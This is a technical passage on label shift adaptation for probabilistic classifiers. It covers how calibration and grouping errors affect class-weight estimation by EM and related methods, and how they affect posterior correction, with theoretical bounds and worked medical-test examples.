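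Predicted probabilities can be miscalibrated, or they can fail to distinguish patients with different risks. Suppose that half of the source patients test positive, and that 90% of those who test positive and 10% of those who test negative are ill. A classifier that outputs 0.99 for a positive test and 0.01 for a negative one distinguishes the two groups but is overconfident about both. A classifier that ignores the test and outputs 0.50 for everyone is calibrated, since half of the source patients are ill, but it gives the same probability to patients with very different risks.

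To separate these errors, take all inputs for which the classifier outputs the same vector of probabilities $s$, and let $c(y|s)$ be the frequency of class $y$ among them. We can then split the logarithm in the divergence:

$$\log\frac{p(y|x)}{\hat p(y|x)} = \log\frac{c(y|s)}{\hat p(y|x)} + \log\frac{p(y|x)}{c(y|s)}$$

The first term on the right is the same for all inputs with output $s$. Averaged over those inputs, the true posterior $p(y|x)$ equals $c(y|s)$, so we can replace one with the other when averaging this term. The result is

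$$R(\hat p) - R^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathrm{KL}(c\,\|\,\hat p)\big]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,c)\big]}_{\text{grouping}}$$

The calibration part is zero if the outputs match the observed frequencies. The grouping part is zero if all inputs with the same output have the same true posterior. For the patients with the test, several possible classifiers have these values:

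| Output for a positive test, a negative test | Calibration part | Grouping part | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 0.70, 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.10, 0.90 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |

The last classifier has by far the highest excess risk, but it is easy to repair because its outputs still distinguish the two groups. Swapping 0.10 and 0.90 gives the true posterior. No remapping of outputs can help the classifier that always outputs 0.50. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) uses that classifier as an example and proves that recalibration, which replaces each output with a function of itself, can remove the calibration part but cannot reduce the grouping part. Reducing the grouping part requires a model that keeps more of the information in the input.

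Separating calibration from the other parts of a forecast's loss has a long history in weather forecasting and statistics. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) separates calibration from the information in a forecast for a broad family of losses. *Novel decompositions of proper scoring rules for classification* (2015) includes a separate grouping loss for both log loss and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the probabilities. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the variance of the true posterior among inputs with the same output. The warning that good calibration can hide large errors dates back to 1977, according to *Calibrating sufficiently* (2021).

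The calibration part is fairly easy to estimate, because the class frequencies among held-out labelled examples with similar outputs approximate $c(y|s)$. Estimating the grouping part would require the true posterior of each input. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) instead estimates a lower bound by dividing the inputs into regions and comparing the class frequencies of different regions among inputs with the same output. If a classifier gives every patient in two equally large regions a 0.70 probability of illness, but 60% are ill in one region and 80% in the other, the grouping part for those patients is at least 0.024. It could be larger, because patients within each region may also have different true posteriors. Using this method, the paper reports grouping loss in pre-trained image and language networks, notably on data from a shifted distribution. Calibration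 alone would therefore not make such a network output the true posterior.

### Which part matters for the weights, and which for the prediction

Maximum-likelihood estimation of the class weights needs calibrated outputs, but it can tolerate grouping. To see why, treat the output $s$ as if it were the input. The classifier computes $s$ from $x$ alone, so if $p(x|y)$ stays the same, $p(s|y)$ does too. The ratio of the target to the source distribution of outputs is therefore

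$$\frac{q(s)}{p(s)} = \sum_y w(y)\,c(y|s)$$

If the classifier is calibrated, $c(y|s)$ is the predicted probability of class $y$. EM then maximises the correct likelihood for the outputs, even if the outputs are far from the true posteriors of individual inputs. With enough target data, the estimated weights approach the true ones, provided the outputs contain enough information to distinguish different class proportions. Grouping makes the estimates noisier because it discards information.

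Miscalibration causes an error that more data cannot remove. Suppose that 20% of the target patients are ill, so that 26% test positive. Maximum likelihood recovers the true prevalence if the classifier outputs 0.90 for a positive test and 0.10 for a negative one. If it outputs 0.99 and 0.01 instead, the estimate is 25.5% however many patients there are, because these outputs imply that false positives are much rarer than they are. BBSE would avoid this error because it doesn't rely on calibration. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, note that experiments had shown how important calibration is for label shift before theory explained why.

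Wen and colleagues bound the squared error of the weights from class probability matching by a multiple of the total excess risk, plus terms that shrink as the sample sizes grow. A low excess risk is therefore sufficient for good weights, but it isn't necessary, because a calibrated classifier can have a large grouping part and still lead to the right weights, as shown above.

Both parts matter for the corrected probabilities. In the earlier example, half of the patients with an output of 0.70 have a true risk of 0.60 and half have a true risk of 0.80. Grouping them does not reduce accuracy in the source, because the patients in both halves are more likely ill than healthy. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux use a similar example to show that a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy can still give every input the wrong probability.

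Suppose that half of the source patients are ill, but only 25% of the target patients, which divides the odds of illness by three. The corrected output is 0.44, which is still calibrated because 44% of the target patients who receive it are ill. But the true risks are now 0.33 and 0.57, so the classifier labels the second half as healthy although they are more likely to be ill. The correction moves the threshold to a source probability of 0.75, which lies between the source risks of the two halves, so grouping them now causes mistakes that it did not cause before.

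*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) splits the loss from bad decisions in the same way. Miscalibration adds no loss if recalibration wouldn't change the decision. Otherwise, the loss it adds is proportional to the distance between the observed frequency and the decision threshold. Grouping adds loss only if inputs with the same output have true probabilities on different sides of the threshold. Whether a classifier is good enough therefore depends on the threshold, and an evaluation at the source threshold can miss errors that matter at the target threshold.

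### Probabilities close to zero

Log loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when a classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.01, 115 when that probability is $10^{-50}$, and infinite when it is zero. A single example with infinite loss makes the average infinite.

An unbounded loss makes it harder to prove that a classifier trained on a finite sample will have low excess risk. Such proofs need to show that the average loss in the sample is close to the expected loss. The standard tools for this assume a bounded loss, since otherwise a few very rare inputs could dominate the expected loss without appearing in the sample.

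Wen and colleagues bound the log loss by truncating the probabilities rather than capping the loss in the analysis, because a capped loss can be small while the actual loss is enormous. They raise every probability below a threshold $t$ to $t$, then scale down the excess of each other probability over $t$ by a common factor so that the total is one again. With $t = 0.01$, the probabilities 0.9, 0.0999 and 0.0001 become 0.891, 0.099 and 0.01. The loss then cannot exceed $-\log t$, which is 4.6 here, and any guarantee applies to the ordinary log loss of the truncated classifier.

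The true posterior can still be arbitrarily close to zero, so its own log loss remains unbounded. Wen and colleagues deal with this by separating the classes whose true probability is at least $t$ from those below it. For the classes below $t$, the unbounded terms cancel in the proof, leaving only the truncated classifier's bounded loss. These classes also occur rarely, so with $k$ classes in total, they contribute at most $k\,t\log(1/t)$ to the truncated classifier's expected loss. For ten classes and $t = 10^{-8}$, this bound is about two millionths.

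Choosing the threshold involves a trade-off. A high threshold keeps the largest possible loss small, so the sample average is more reliable, but the classifier can't represent small probabilities accurately. A low threshold allows accurate small probabilities but also much larger losses. For an input that certainly belongs to one of two classes, truncation leads to an excess risk of at least $-\log(1-t)$:

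| Threshold | Largest possible loss | Least excess risk if the true probability is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.010 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 18.4 | 0.00000001 |

Lowering the threshold $t$ does little harm because the largest loss grows only logarithmically, while the excess risk falls almost in proportion to $t$. In their 2025 analysis, Wen and colleagues let $t$ shrink at least as fast as one over the number of source examples. Their 2023 analysis used a threshold that shrinks more slowly, at a rate that depends on the number of input features and the smoothness of the posterior. In the 2023 experiments, they set it to $10^{-8}$.

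Posterior correction is another reason to choose a low truncation threshold, because a large class weight magnifies the truncated probabilities. For example, if a disease affects 0.5% of the source population and 50% of the target population, its class weight is 100. A patient who certainly doesn't have the disease should get a probability of zero, but truncating at 0.01 and then correcting gives 67%. With a threshold of $10^{-8}$, the result is about two in a million. Leaving the probabilities untruncated is also risky, because if the classifier wrongly outputs exactly zero for a sick patient, correction leaves it at zero, whatever the class weight.

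## Bounding the error of the corrected classifier

If the class weights are exactly right, a classifier's excess cross-entropy risk in the target after posterior correction is at most its excess risk in the source times the largest class weight. If the weights are estimated, their error adds to this bound, and some of that error also comes from poor posteriors.

### Separating the two errors

Let $R_p(\hat p)$ be the classifier's expected log loss in the source and $R_p^*$ the lowest possible loss there. $R_q$ and $R_q^*$ are the same quantities in the target. The corrected classifier $\hat q$ combines estimated posteriors with estimated weights. To separate the two sources of error, Wen and colleagues introduce an intermediate predictor that uses the estimated posteriors with the true weights:

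$$\tilde q(y|x) = \frac{w(y)\,\hat p(y|x)}{\sum_m w(m)\,\hat p(m|x)}$$

Adding and subtracting its risk splits the target excess risk in two:

$$R_q(\hat q) - R_q^* = \underbrace{R_q(\tilde q) - R_q^*}_{\text{from the posteriors}} + \underbrace{R_q(\hat q) - R_q(\tilde q)}_{\text{from the weights}}$$

A user who doesn't know the true weights cannot compute $\tilde q$, but the proof only needs it to exist.

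In the earlier diagnostic test example, the source probability of illness is 90% after a positive result and 10% after a negative one. The overconfident classifier that outputs 0.99 and 0.01 has a source excess risk of 0.144. If the share of ill patients falls from half to 20%, maximum likelihood with these outputs estimates that share as 25.5%.

| Predictor | Probability of illness, positive test | Probability of illness, negative test | Target excess risk |
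|---|---|---|---|
| True target posterior | 0.69 | 0.027 | 0 |
| True weights, overconfident posteriors | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.136 |
| Estimated weights, overconfident posteriors | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.153 |

The posteriors contribute 0.136 and the weights 0.017. Even the 0.017 is due to the overconfident outputs, which distorted the estimated prevalence.

### The error from the posteriors

The bound on the first part has a short proof. Let $s(x) = \sum_m w(m)\,p(m|x)$ and $\hat s(x) = \sum_m w(m)\,\hat p(m|x)$ be the denominators of the correction with the true and the estimated posteriors. Dividing the true target posterior by $\tilde q$ cancels the class weight, so

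$$\log\frac{q(y|x)}{\tilde q(y|x)} = \log\frac{p(y|x)}{\hat p(y|x)} + \log\frac{\hat s(x)}{s(x)}$$

The excess risk is the average of this logarithm over the target. Under label shift, $q(x) = s(x)\,p(x)$ and $q(y|x) = w(y)\,p(y|x)/s(x)$, so we can write it as an average over the source:

$$R_q(\tilde q) - R_q^* = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_y w(y)\,p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{\hat p(y|x)} + s(x)\log\frac{\hat s(x)}{s(x)}\right]$$

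The logarithm of a number is never more than the number minus one. The last term is therefore at most $\hat s(x) - s(x)$, which equals $\sum_y w(y)\,[\hat p(y|x) - p(y|x)]$. This gives

$$R_q(\tilde q) - R_q^* \le \mathbb{E}_p\left[\sum_y w(y)\left(p(y|x)\log\frac{p(y|x)}{\hat p(y|x)} + \hat p(y|x) - p(y|x)\right)\right]$$

The same inequality shows that each expression in round brackets is at least zero. Replacing every weight with the largest one, $w_{\max}$, can therefore only increase the sum. The differences $\hat p(y|x) - p(y|x)$ then add up to zero, which leaves the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the source posteriors:

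$$R_q(\tilde q) - R_q^* \le w_{\max}\,\big[R_p(\hat p) - R_p^*\big]$$

This result assumes label shift but nothing about how the classifier was trained. Wen and colleagues state the same relationship with an unspecified constant in place of $w_{\max}$.

In the diagnostic test example, the weights are 0.4 and 1.6, so the bound is 1.6 × 0.144, or 0.231, while the actual value was 0.136. The bound can be much closer to the actual value. Suppose a disease rises from 1% of the source to 10% of the target, so its weight is 10. For patients whose true source probability is 0.001 and whose predicted probability is 0.0001, the contribution to the excess risk grows by a factor of 9.97. Therefore, no general constant smaller than the largest weight would work.

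The line before the last step of the proof is more informative than the final bound, because it multiplies the error for each class by that class's own weight and so shows that the direction of the shift matters as well as its size. Among the patients with a source risk of 70% and an output of 0.99, most of the excess risk comes from the healthy ones. If the share of ill patients falls from 50% to 20%, the healthy class has a weight of 1.6, and the whole group's contribution to the excess risk rises by 38%. If the share rises to 80%, the healthy class has a weight of 0.4, and the group's contribution falls by 58%.

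The bound also gives a reason to train on balanced classes when the target proportions are unknown. A class weight cannot exceed one divided by the class's source prior, so with $k$ equally common classes in the source, $w_{\max}$ is at most $k$. If a class makes up only 0.5% of the source, its weight could be as high as 200. However, if balancing means discarding examples, the source excess risk may rise.

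The bound gives only a weak guarantee on accuracy. Combined with the square-root inequality between classification error and excess risk, it implies that the target error rate is at most $\sqrt{2\,w_{\max}\,[R_p(\hat p) - R_p^*]}$ above the best possible. If the source excess risk is 0.01 and the largest weight is 1.9, the error rate is only guaranteed to be within 19.5 percentage points of the best possible.

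### The error from the weights

If the posteriors and the source priors are exact, the second part is at most the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true target priors to the estimated ones. Suppose 10% of the target patients are ill, but the estimate is 14.7%, as in the experiment by Saerens and colleagues. The wrong weights add at most 0.010 to the log loss. An estimate of 1% could add as much as 0.14. An estimate of zero makes the excess risk infinite, because the corrected classifier assigns zero probability to a disease that some patients have.

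When the error in the priors is small, this divergence grows with the square of that error, so halving the error cuts the divergence to about a quarter. This is why the theory uses the squared error of the weights.

When the posteriors are estimated, their error interacts with the error of the weights. In the proof by Wen and colleagues, the change in log loss from $\tilde q$ to $\hat q$ includes a term that is the product of the two errors. The product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, so this term adds a multiple of the source excess risk to the bound. The two errors can also offset each other. If a classifier overstates the odds of illness for everyone, underestimating the prevalence partly corrects the overstatement, and the wrong weights give better predictions than the true ones.

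The remaining task is to bound the weight error itself. For class probability matching, which chooses weights that make the reweighted target posteriors average to the source priors, Wen and colleagues prove that with high probability

$$\|\hat w - w\|^2 \le c\left(R_p(\hat p) - R_p^* + \frac{\log n}{n} + \frac{\log m}{m}\right)$$

for $n$ labelled source examples, $m$ unlabelled target inputs and a constant $c$. The proof has three steps:

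1. Wrong posteriors put the matching equations out of balance. The average squared error in the predicted probability of any class is at most the source excess risk, which limits the size of this imbalance.
2. Using finite samples adds the two logarithmic terms. The first comes from estimating the source priors, and the second from averaging over the target inputs.
3. The imbalance in the equations limits the error in the weights, provided that changing the weights changes the equations enough.

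The third step can make the constant very large because it multiplies the imbalance by $2/(p_{\min}\sigma)$. Here $p_{\min}$ is the smallest source prior, and $\sigma$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $\mathbb{E}_p[p(i|x)\,p(j|x)]$, which is the soft confusion matrix of a classifier that outputs the true posterior. In the diagnostic test example, $\sigma$ is 0.32 and the factor is 12.5, or 156 after squaring. For a weak test whose results correspond to risks of 55% and 45%, $\sigma$ is 0.005 and the squared factor is 640,000. Like BBSE, class probability matching therefore has difficulty with classes that are hard to tell apart.

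Putting the parts together gives a bound of the same form for the corrected classifier:

$$R_q(\hat q) - R_q^* \le c'\left(R_p(\hat p) - R_p^* + \frac{\log n}{n} + \frac{\log m}{m}\right)$$

The posterior error enters this bound twice, directly and through the weights. Both contributions are at most proportional to the source excess risk, so one term can cover both. A bound in terms of calibration error can be tighter for the weights.

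### What the theory assumes

Besides label shift and the presence of every target class in the source, the full theory needs several assumptions:

- **Linear independence.** The class-conditional distributions must be linearly independent, so that the target inputs determine the class proportions.
- **Smoothness.** The posteriors of two inputs may differ by at most a constant times their distance raised to the power $\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is at most 1. Nearby examples then provide information about an input that isn't in the training data. A smaller $\alpha$ allows sharper changes and makes learning slower.
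- **Few very small posteriors.** The share of source inputs for which a class has a probability below $t$ may be at most a constant times $t^\beta$. Log loss is very sensitive to errors in small probabilities, so learning is faster if they are rare. With $\beta = 0$, the condition always holds but doesn't help.
- **A bounded density ratio.** Wherever target inputs occur, $q(x)/p(x)$ must stay above some positive constant. This ratio is the denominator in posterior correction, and dividing by a number close to zero would magnify small errors. A related condition requires enough source inputs near every target input.
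- **Regularity.** The denominator must also stay away from zero when it uses the estimated posteriors, with either the true or the estimated weights.

The density ratio is the average of the class weights under the source posterior, so it lies between the smallest and largest weights and cannot approach zero if every class occurs in the target. When a class disappears, its weight is zero, so the ratio is close to zero for any input that almost certainly belonged to that class in the source. Any such inputs that still occur in the target must belong to another class, and the correction depends on tiny posteriors that are hard to estimate.

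Regularity is unusual because it concerns the algorithm's output as well as the data. Users can partly check it by computing the smallest denominator across their target inputs. A value close to zero indicates that the correction is unstable for that input.

Wen and colleagues state only the smoothness and small-posterior conditions in their 2025 theorem, but their proof uses results from their 2024 paper that also assume linear independence and that every class occurs in the target. Their 2023 analysis allows missing classes but requires the density-ratio and regularity assumptions.

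### How quickly more data reduce the error

The bounds so far apply to any source excess risk. To show how it falls as $n$ grows, Wen and colleagues analyse *kernel logistic regression*. This method gives each class a score, built from bell-shaped functions centred on the training examples, and converts the scores to probabilities with the softmax function. It minimises log loss plus a penalty on complicated score functions. With truncated probabilities and suitable settings, its target excess risk after correction is, with high probability, at most of order

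$$n^{-\theta+\xi} + \frac{\log m}{m}, \qquad \theta = \frac{(1+\min(\beta,1))\,\alpha}{(1+\min(\beta,1))\,\alpha + d}$$

where $d$ is the number of input features and $\xi$ is a positive number that can be as small as we like.

The exponent comes from choosing the width $\gamma$ of the bell-shaped functions. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, wide functions blur the posterior and cause an error of order $\gamma^2$. Narrow functions follow the posterior more closely, but each estimated probability depends on fewer examples, which causes an error of order $\gamma^{-d}/n$. Setting $\gamma = n^{-1/(2+d)}$ makes both errors of order $n^{-2/(2+d)}$.

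With many features, this rate is extremely slow, because even a large sample contains few examples close to any given input. The table omits constants and $\xi$, and sets $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 1, the most favourable case.

| Features | Exponent $\theta$ | Source term with 10,000 examples | Increase in examples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 4 times |
| 10 | 1/6 | 0.22 | 64 times |
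| 20 | 1/11 | 0.43 | 2,048 times |
| 61 | 2/63 | 0.75 | 3 billion times |

For comparison, a classifier that assigns a probability of 0.50 to each of two equally common classes for every input has an excess risk of at most 0.69. The missing constants could change these numbers greatly, so they do not predict the actual loss, but they show that the theory guarantees little with 20 features.

The small-posterior condition can slow the rate further. With two features and $\beta = 0$, the source term for 10,000 examples is 0.046 instead of 0.01. A $\beta$ near zero is realistic when the classes are easy to tell apart, because most classes then have posterior probabilities near zero for most inputs. The worst-case rate doesn't reflect that such problems are often easy in practice.

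Wen and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, some source and target distributions that satisfy the assumptions lead to an excess risk of at least order $n^{-\theta} + 1/m$ with at least a fixed probability, about 2% in the proof. This lower bound matches the upper one apart from $\xi$ and the logarithm, so kernel logistic regression with posterior correction is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no other method has a worst-case error that falls at a faster rate.

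The two terms of the lower bound come from different constructions. For the source term, the source and target are identical, so the only difficulty is learning posteriors from $n$ examples. For the target term, the proof uses two targets whose class proportions differ by an amount of order $1/\sqrt m$. That difference is too small to detect reliably from $m$ unlabelled inputs, so any algorithm will sometimes choose the wrong proportions. The resulting error is of order $1/m$, the square of the difference.

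Wen and colleagues note that BBSE-type methods can achieve the same optimal rate as class probability matching if the distributions of the classifier's predictions within each class are linearly independent. Optimality is therefore not a reason to prefer class probability matching to other estimators. The methods differ in the constants, which the rate does not include.

The upper bound on classification error is roughly the square root of the bound on excess risk, and it matches the lower bound if $\beta$ is at least 1. With 10,000 source examples and two features, the source term becomes 0.1, or ten percentage points, ignoring constants.

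### Why extra target data stop helping

Unlabelled target inputs reduce only the second term of the bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the source term is 0.01 for 10,000 source examples with two features. The total is then 0.02 with 100 target inputs, 0.011 with 1,000 and 0.010001 with a million. Increasing the source sample to 100,000 would lower the source term to 0.003.

In general, the target term stops dominating when $m$ reaches about $n^\theta$, which is always less than $n$. Beyond that point, more target inputs still improve the estimates of the $k$ weights, but $k$ weights cannot correct a posterior that is too high for some patients and too low for others. The lower bound applies to every algorithm, so no better use of the unlabelled inputs can remove this limit in the worst case.

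Wen and colleagues looked for this plateau on Dionis, a dataset with 355 classes and 61 features. They used 10,000, 12,000 or 14,200 source examples and between 500 and 5,000 target inputs. For each source sample size, accuracy rose until there were about 3,000 target inputs and then levelled off, which is similar to the plateau near 3,550 in their 2023 experiments. With enough target inputs, larger source samples gave higher accuracy.

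The experiment supports the general shape of the bound but not its numerical values. With 14,200 source examples and 61 features, $n^\theta$ is only 1.4 in the most favourable case. If the constants were close to 1, accuracy would have levelled off after one or two target inputs. A more practical explanation for the plateau is that 3,000 inputs, about eight per class, may be enough to tell common classes from rare ones. Accuracy can also level off before log loss does, since small changes in the weights rarely change the most probable class.

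### Accuracy on three datasets

Wen and colleagues also compared corrected and uncorrected kernel logistic regression on Dionis and two six-class datasets, Gas Sensor and Satimage. In the label shift experiments, the source was balanced. They drew uneven target proportions at random, then estimated them from unlabelled inputs. In the long-tailed experiments, the source was uneven and the target was known to be balanced. They repeated each experiment 100 times and chose the model's settings by cross-validated log loss instead of accuracy.

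| Dataset | Label shift, uncorrected | Label shift, corrected | Long-tailed, uncorrected | Long-tailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dionis | 77.7% | 82.7% | 80.7% | 83.7% |
| Gas Sensor | 96.1% | 96.5% | 85.6% | 90.5% |
| Satimage | 89.8% | 96.5% | 80.5% | 84.6% |

Correction raised average accuracy in all six comparisons. The gain on Gas Sensor under label shift was small compared with the standard deviation between runs, which was about one percentage point. The uncorrected model was already 96% accurate there, which left little room for improvement.

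These results show that correction is useful when label shift holds by construction. They don't test the bound on excess risk, because accuracy can improve while some corrected probabilities remain far from the truth. They also don't test the exponent $\theta$, which would require measuring how quickly the excess risk falls as the source sample grows. That measurement requires the true posterior, which is known for simulated data.

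### What the theory leaves out for deep networks

The bound with the largest class weight applies to any classifier, including a deep network, but there is no useful guarantee that the network's source excess risk is low. Wen and colleagues expect their method of handling unbounded log loss to work for other models that minimise this loss, but they leave extending it to deep networks for future work.

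Wen and colleagues' 2024 paper bounds a network's source excess risk by the sum of the error of the best network of the chosen design and a term of order $\sqrt{V\log n/n}$ for learning from only $n$ examples. Here $V$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many examples the networks can label in every possible way. For a modern network, $V$ is usually far larger than $n$. Their CIFAR-100 experiments use 40,000 training images, so if $V$ were one million, the second term would be about 16. Assigning each of the 100 classes a probability of 1% gives a log loss of only 4.6, so the bound provides no useful guarantee.

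The proof also assumes that no output falls below a fixed positive number, and the constant grows as that number shrinks. Long training often pushes outputs very close to zero. The proof applies to the network with the lowest possible training loss, but the network a developer obtains depends on the optimiser and on when training stops. A developer therefore cannot use the theory to predict whether another 50 epochs will improve the posteriors or make them overconfident.

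Wen and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 for different numbers of epochs, calibrated them, and corrected them for a target with only ten of the 100 classes. Networks with higher accuracy and lower log loss on the source data also did better on both measures on the target data. This agrees with the bound, but longer training may have improved many aspects of the networks. A stricter test would compare networks with equal accuracy and different excess risks.

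Developers can still get a rough guarantee from held-out source data. Log loss cannot be negative, so the excess risk is never larger than the log loss. If a network's expected source log loss is 0.05 and the largest class weight is 1.9, its target excess risk with the true weights is at most 0.095. The bound is useful only when the input nearly determines the class. If the true posterior has a log loss of 0.60, the bound for a perfect classifier is 1.14, although its excess risk is zero.

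## How poor probability estimates make the correction fail

Posterior correction can turn a harmless error in a classifier's probability estimates into a serious one. Poor estimates can also distort the class weights, sometimes so much that EM indicates a large shift in class proportions when there is none. Labelled source data can reveal most of these failures, but a classifier that passes one check may still fail another.

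### Small errors near zero

Suppose half of the source patients are ill, but the target is a hospital ward where 99% are. The class weights are 1.98 for the ill and 0.02 for the healthy, so the correction multiplies the odds of illness by 99. One patient has a true probability of illness of 0.001 in the source, but the classifier outputs 0.01. In the source, this error would hardly matter. In the ward, the patient's true probability is 0.09, but the corrected output is 0.50.

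The same correction shrinks errors elsewhere on the scale:

| True source probability | Classifier's output | True target probability | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.917 | 0.961 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.9989 | 0.9975 |

In log-odds, the error doesn't change at all. The correction adds $\log 99$ to both the true and the estimated log-odds, so the difference between them stays the same:

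$$\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} - \log\frac{0.001}{0.999} \approx 2.31 \approx \log\frac{0.50}{0.50} - \log\frac{0.09}{0.91}$$

The classifier overstated the odds of illness tenfold even before the correction. A tenfold change in the odds moves a probability very little near zero but a lot in the middle of the scale. If $p$ and $q$ are a patient's source and target probabilities, the correction multiplies a very small error in $p$ by about $q(1-q)/[p(1-p)]$. In this ward, that factor is close to 99 for source probabilities near zero and close to 1/99 for those near one.

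This is consistent with the bound from the previous section, which limits the target excess risk to 1.98 times the source excess risk if the weights are right. For patients like the first one in the table, the Kullback-Leibler divergence rises 58-fold, from 0.0067 to 0.39. But such patients are about 46 times rarer in the ward than in the source, so their contribution to the average rises by only 27%. If they made up 40% of the source, they would make up 0.9% of the ward. The average excess risk therefore stays low, even though each of these patients gets a probability of 50% instead of 9%.

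To detect this problem, users need to check the small outputs separately. Among 1,000 held-out source patients with outputs near 0.01, about ten should be ill if the outputs are accurate, but only about one if the true probability is 0.001. With 100 patients, the expected numbers are 1 and 0.1, which are too close to tell apart. Averaging the gap between outputs and observed frequencies over all patients would hide the problem, because these patients' outputs are off by less than one percentage point.

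### Wrong confidence biases the weights

Garg and colleagues give an example in which maximum likelihood gets the weights wrong however many target inputs it has. The input $x$ is a single number that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +1 in class A and −1 in class B. The classes are equally common in the source. Suppose that class A makes up 90% of the target.

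The classifier uses only the sign of $x$. It gives class A a probability of $h$ if $x$ is positive and $1-h$ if $x$ is negative. $x$ is positive for about 84% of class A and 16% of class B, so the classifier is calibrated if $h = 0.84$.

In the target, $x$ is positive for 0.9 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.159 = 77.3% of inputs. If the outputs were calibrated and class A had a share of $\hat q(A)$, that figure would be $h\,\hat q(A) + (1-h)(1-\hat q(A))$. Maximum likelihood chooses the share that makes the two equal, if there is one:

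$$\hat q(A) = \frac{0.773 - (1-h)}{2h-1}$$

| Probability $h$ | Estimated share of class A | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (overconfident) | 80% | 90% |
| 0.84 (calibrated) | 90% | 90% |
| 0.70 (underconfident) | 100% | 90% |

With $h = 0.70$, the formula gives class A a share of 118%. Even a target made up entirely of class A should then have a positive $x$ only 70% of the time, which is less often than observed, so the maximum likelihood estimate is 100%. The estimate is also 100% for any other $h$ between 0.5 and 0.773. The correction then gives class B a probability of zero, although 10% of target inputs belong to it.

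As long as the estimate stays below 100%, its error is

$$\hat q(A) - q(A) = \frac{(2q(A)-1)(0.841-h)}{2h-1}$$

Garg and colleagues' expression is four times the absolute value of this, because it sums the errors in both class weights and each weight is twice its class's share. The error grows with the miscalibration, $0.841-h$, and with the shift, $2q(A)-1$. If the classes are equally common in the target, as they are in the source, the error is zero for every $h$, so running EM on ordinary held-out source data would not reveal the miscalibration.

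A better check is to resample the held-out source data so that 90% of the examples belong to class A, hide the labels and run EM. With $h = 0.95$, EM would estimate class A's share at 80%. Users can also compare EM with BBSE, which doesn't need calibrated outputs and returns 90% for every $h$. If the two methods disagree by more than chance would explain, poor calibration is a likely reason. Saerens and Decaestecker recommend reliability diagrams, which plot observed class frequencies against predicted probabilities.

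The bad weights make the corrected probabilities worse. When $x$ is negative, class A has a true target probability of 0.63, so the best rule based on the sign of $x$ is to predict A every time. With $h = 0.95$, the corrected probability of A for negative $x$ is 0.32 with the right weights and 0.18 with EM's. Both are below 0.5, so accuracy stays at 84% instead of rising to 90%. With $h = 0.70$, EM's weights give 90% accuracy, but the log loss is infinite because the corrected classifier assigns class B zero probability.

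For the general case, Garg and colleagues prove that the error of the weights is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt m} + \mathcal{E}\right)$$

where $m$ is the number of target inputs. The calibration error $\mathcal{E}$ is the root mean square distance between the predicted probabilities and the class frequencies among inputs with the same output. As in the bounds for other estimators, $\sigma$ is small if the classifier's outputs barely distinguish the classes. More target data reduce the first term but not the second. With three or more classes, it isn't enough for each class's probability to be calibrated separately. The whole vector of probabilities has to be.

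### Biased outputs look like a shift

A classifier's outputs can also be too high on average for one class. EM may then report a shift even if the target is identical to the source. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, prove exactly when this happens. With no shift and unlimited data, EM returns the source priors it started from if and only if, for every class,

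$$\hat p(y) = \mathbb{E}_p\big[\hat p(y|x)\big]$$

The proof follows one round of EM, starting with the estimated target priors equal to the source priors. Every class weight is then 1, so the first step leaves the outputs unchanged. The second step averages them, which gives $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat p(y|x)]$. If this average equals $\hat p(y)$ for every class, EM has already converged. Otherwise, EM moves away from the source priors and cannot converge to them later, because it can only converge to a point that another round would leave unchanged.

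Suppose half of the source patients are ill and half test positive. The true risk of illness is 90% after a positive test and 10% after a negative one, but the classifier outputs 95% and 20%. Its average output is 57.5%, above the true prevalence of 50%. If the target population is the same as the source, EM raises the estimated prevalence from 50% to 57.5% in the first round and eventually to 64%. A patient with a negative test then gets a corrected probability of 31%, although the true risk is 10%.

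Alexandari and colleagues' repair is to use the average output on held-out source data as the source prior, instead of the share of labels. EM then starts at 57.5% in this example and stays there, so both weights are 1. The repair also helps if the prevalence really does fall to 20%, though it doesn't recover the exact weights:

| Target prevalence | True weights (ill, healthy) | EM with counted labels | EM with average outputs |
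|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.28, 0.72 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.40, 1.60 | 0.61, 1.39 | 0.46, 1.74 |

The repair corrects only the weights, so the outputs are still biased. Without a shift, patients with a negative test still get a probability of 0.20, and the estimated prevalence is still 57.5%.

The choice of source prior made a large difference when Alexandari and colleagues tested a network that sorted photographs of the retina into five grades of diabetic eye disease. In the source data, 73% of the photographs showed healthy retinas. The researchers calibrated the network with temperature scaling, which divides all logits by the same number and cannot remove a bias towards particular classes. The table shows how EM then changed accuracy, in percentage points, for different numbers of calibration examples.

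| Share healthy in the target | Source prior from counted labels | Source prior from average outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −64.5 to −65.3 | +2.2 to +2.7 |
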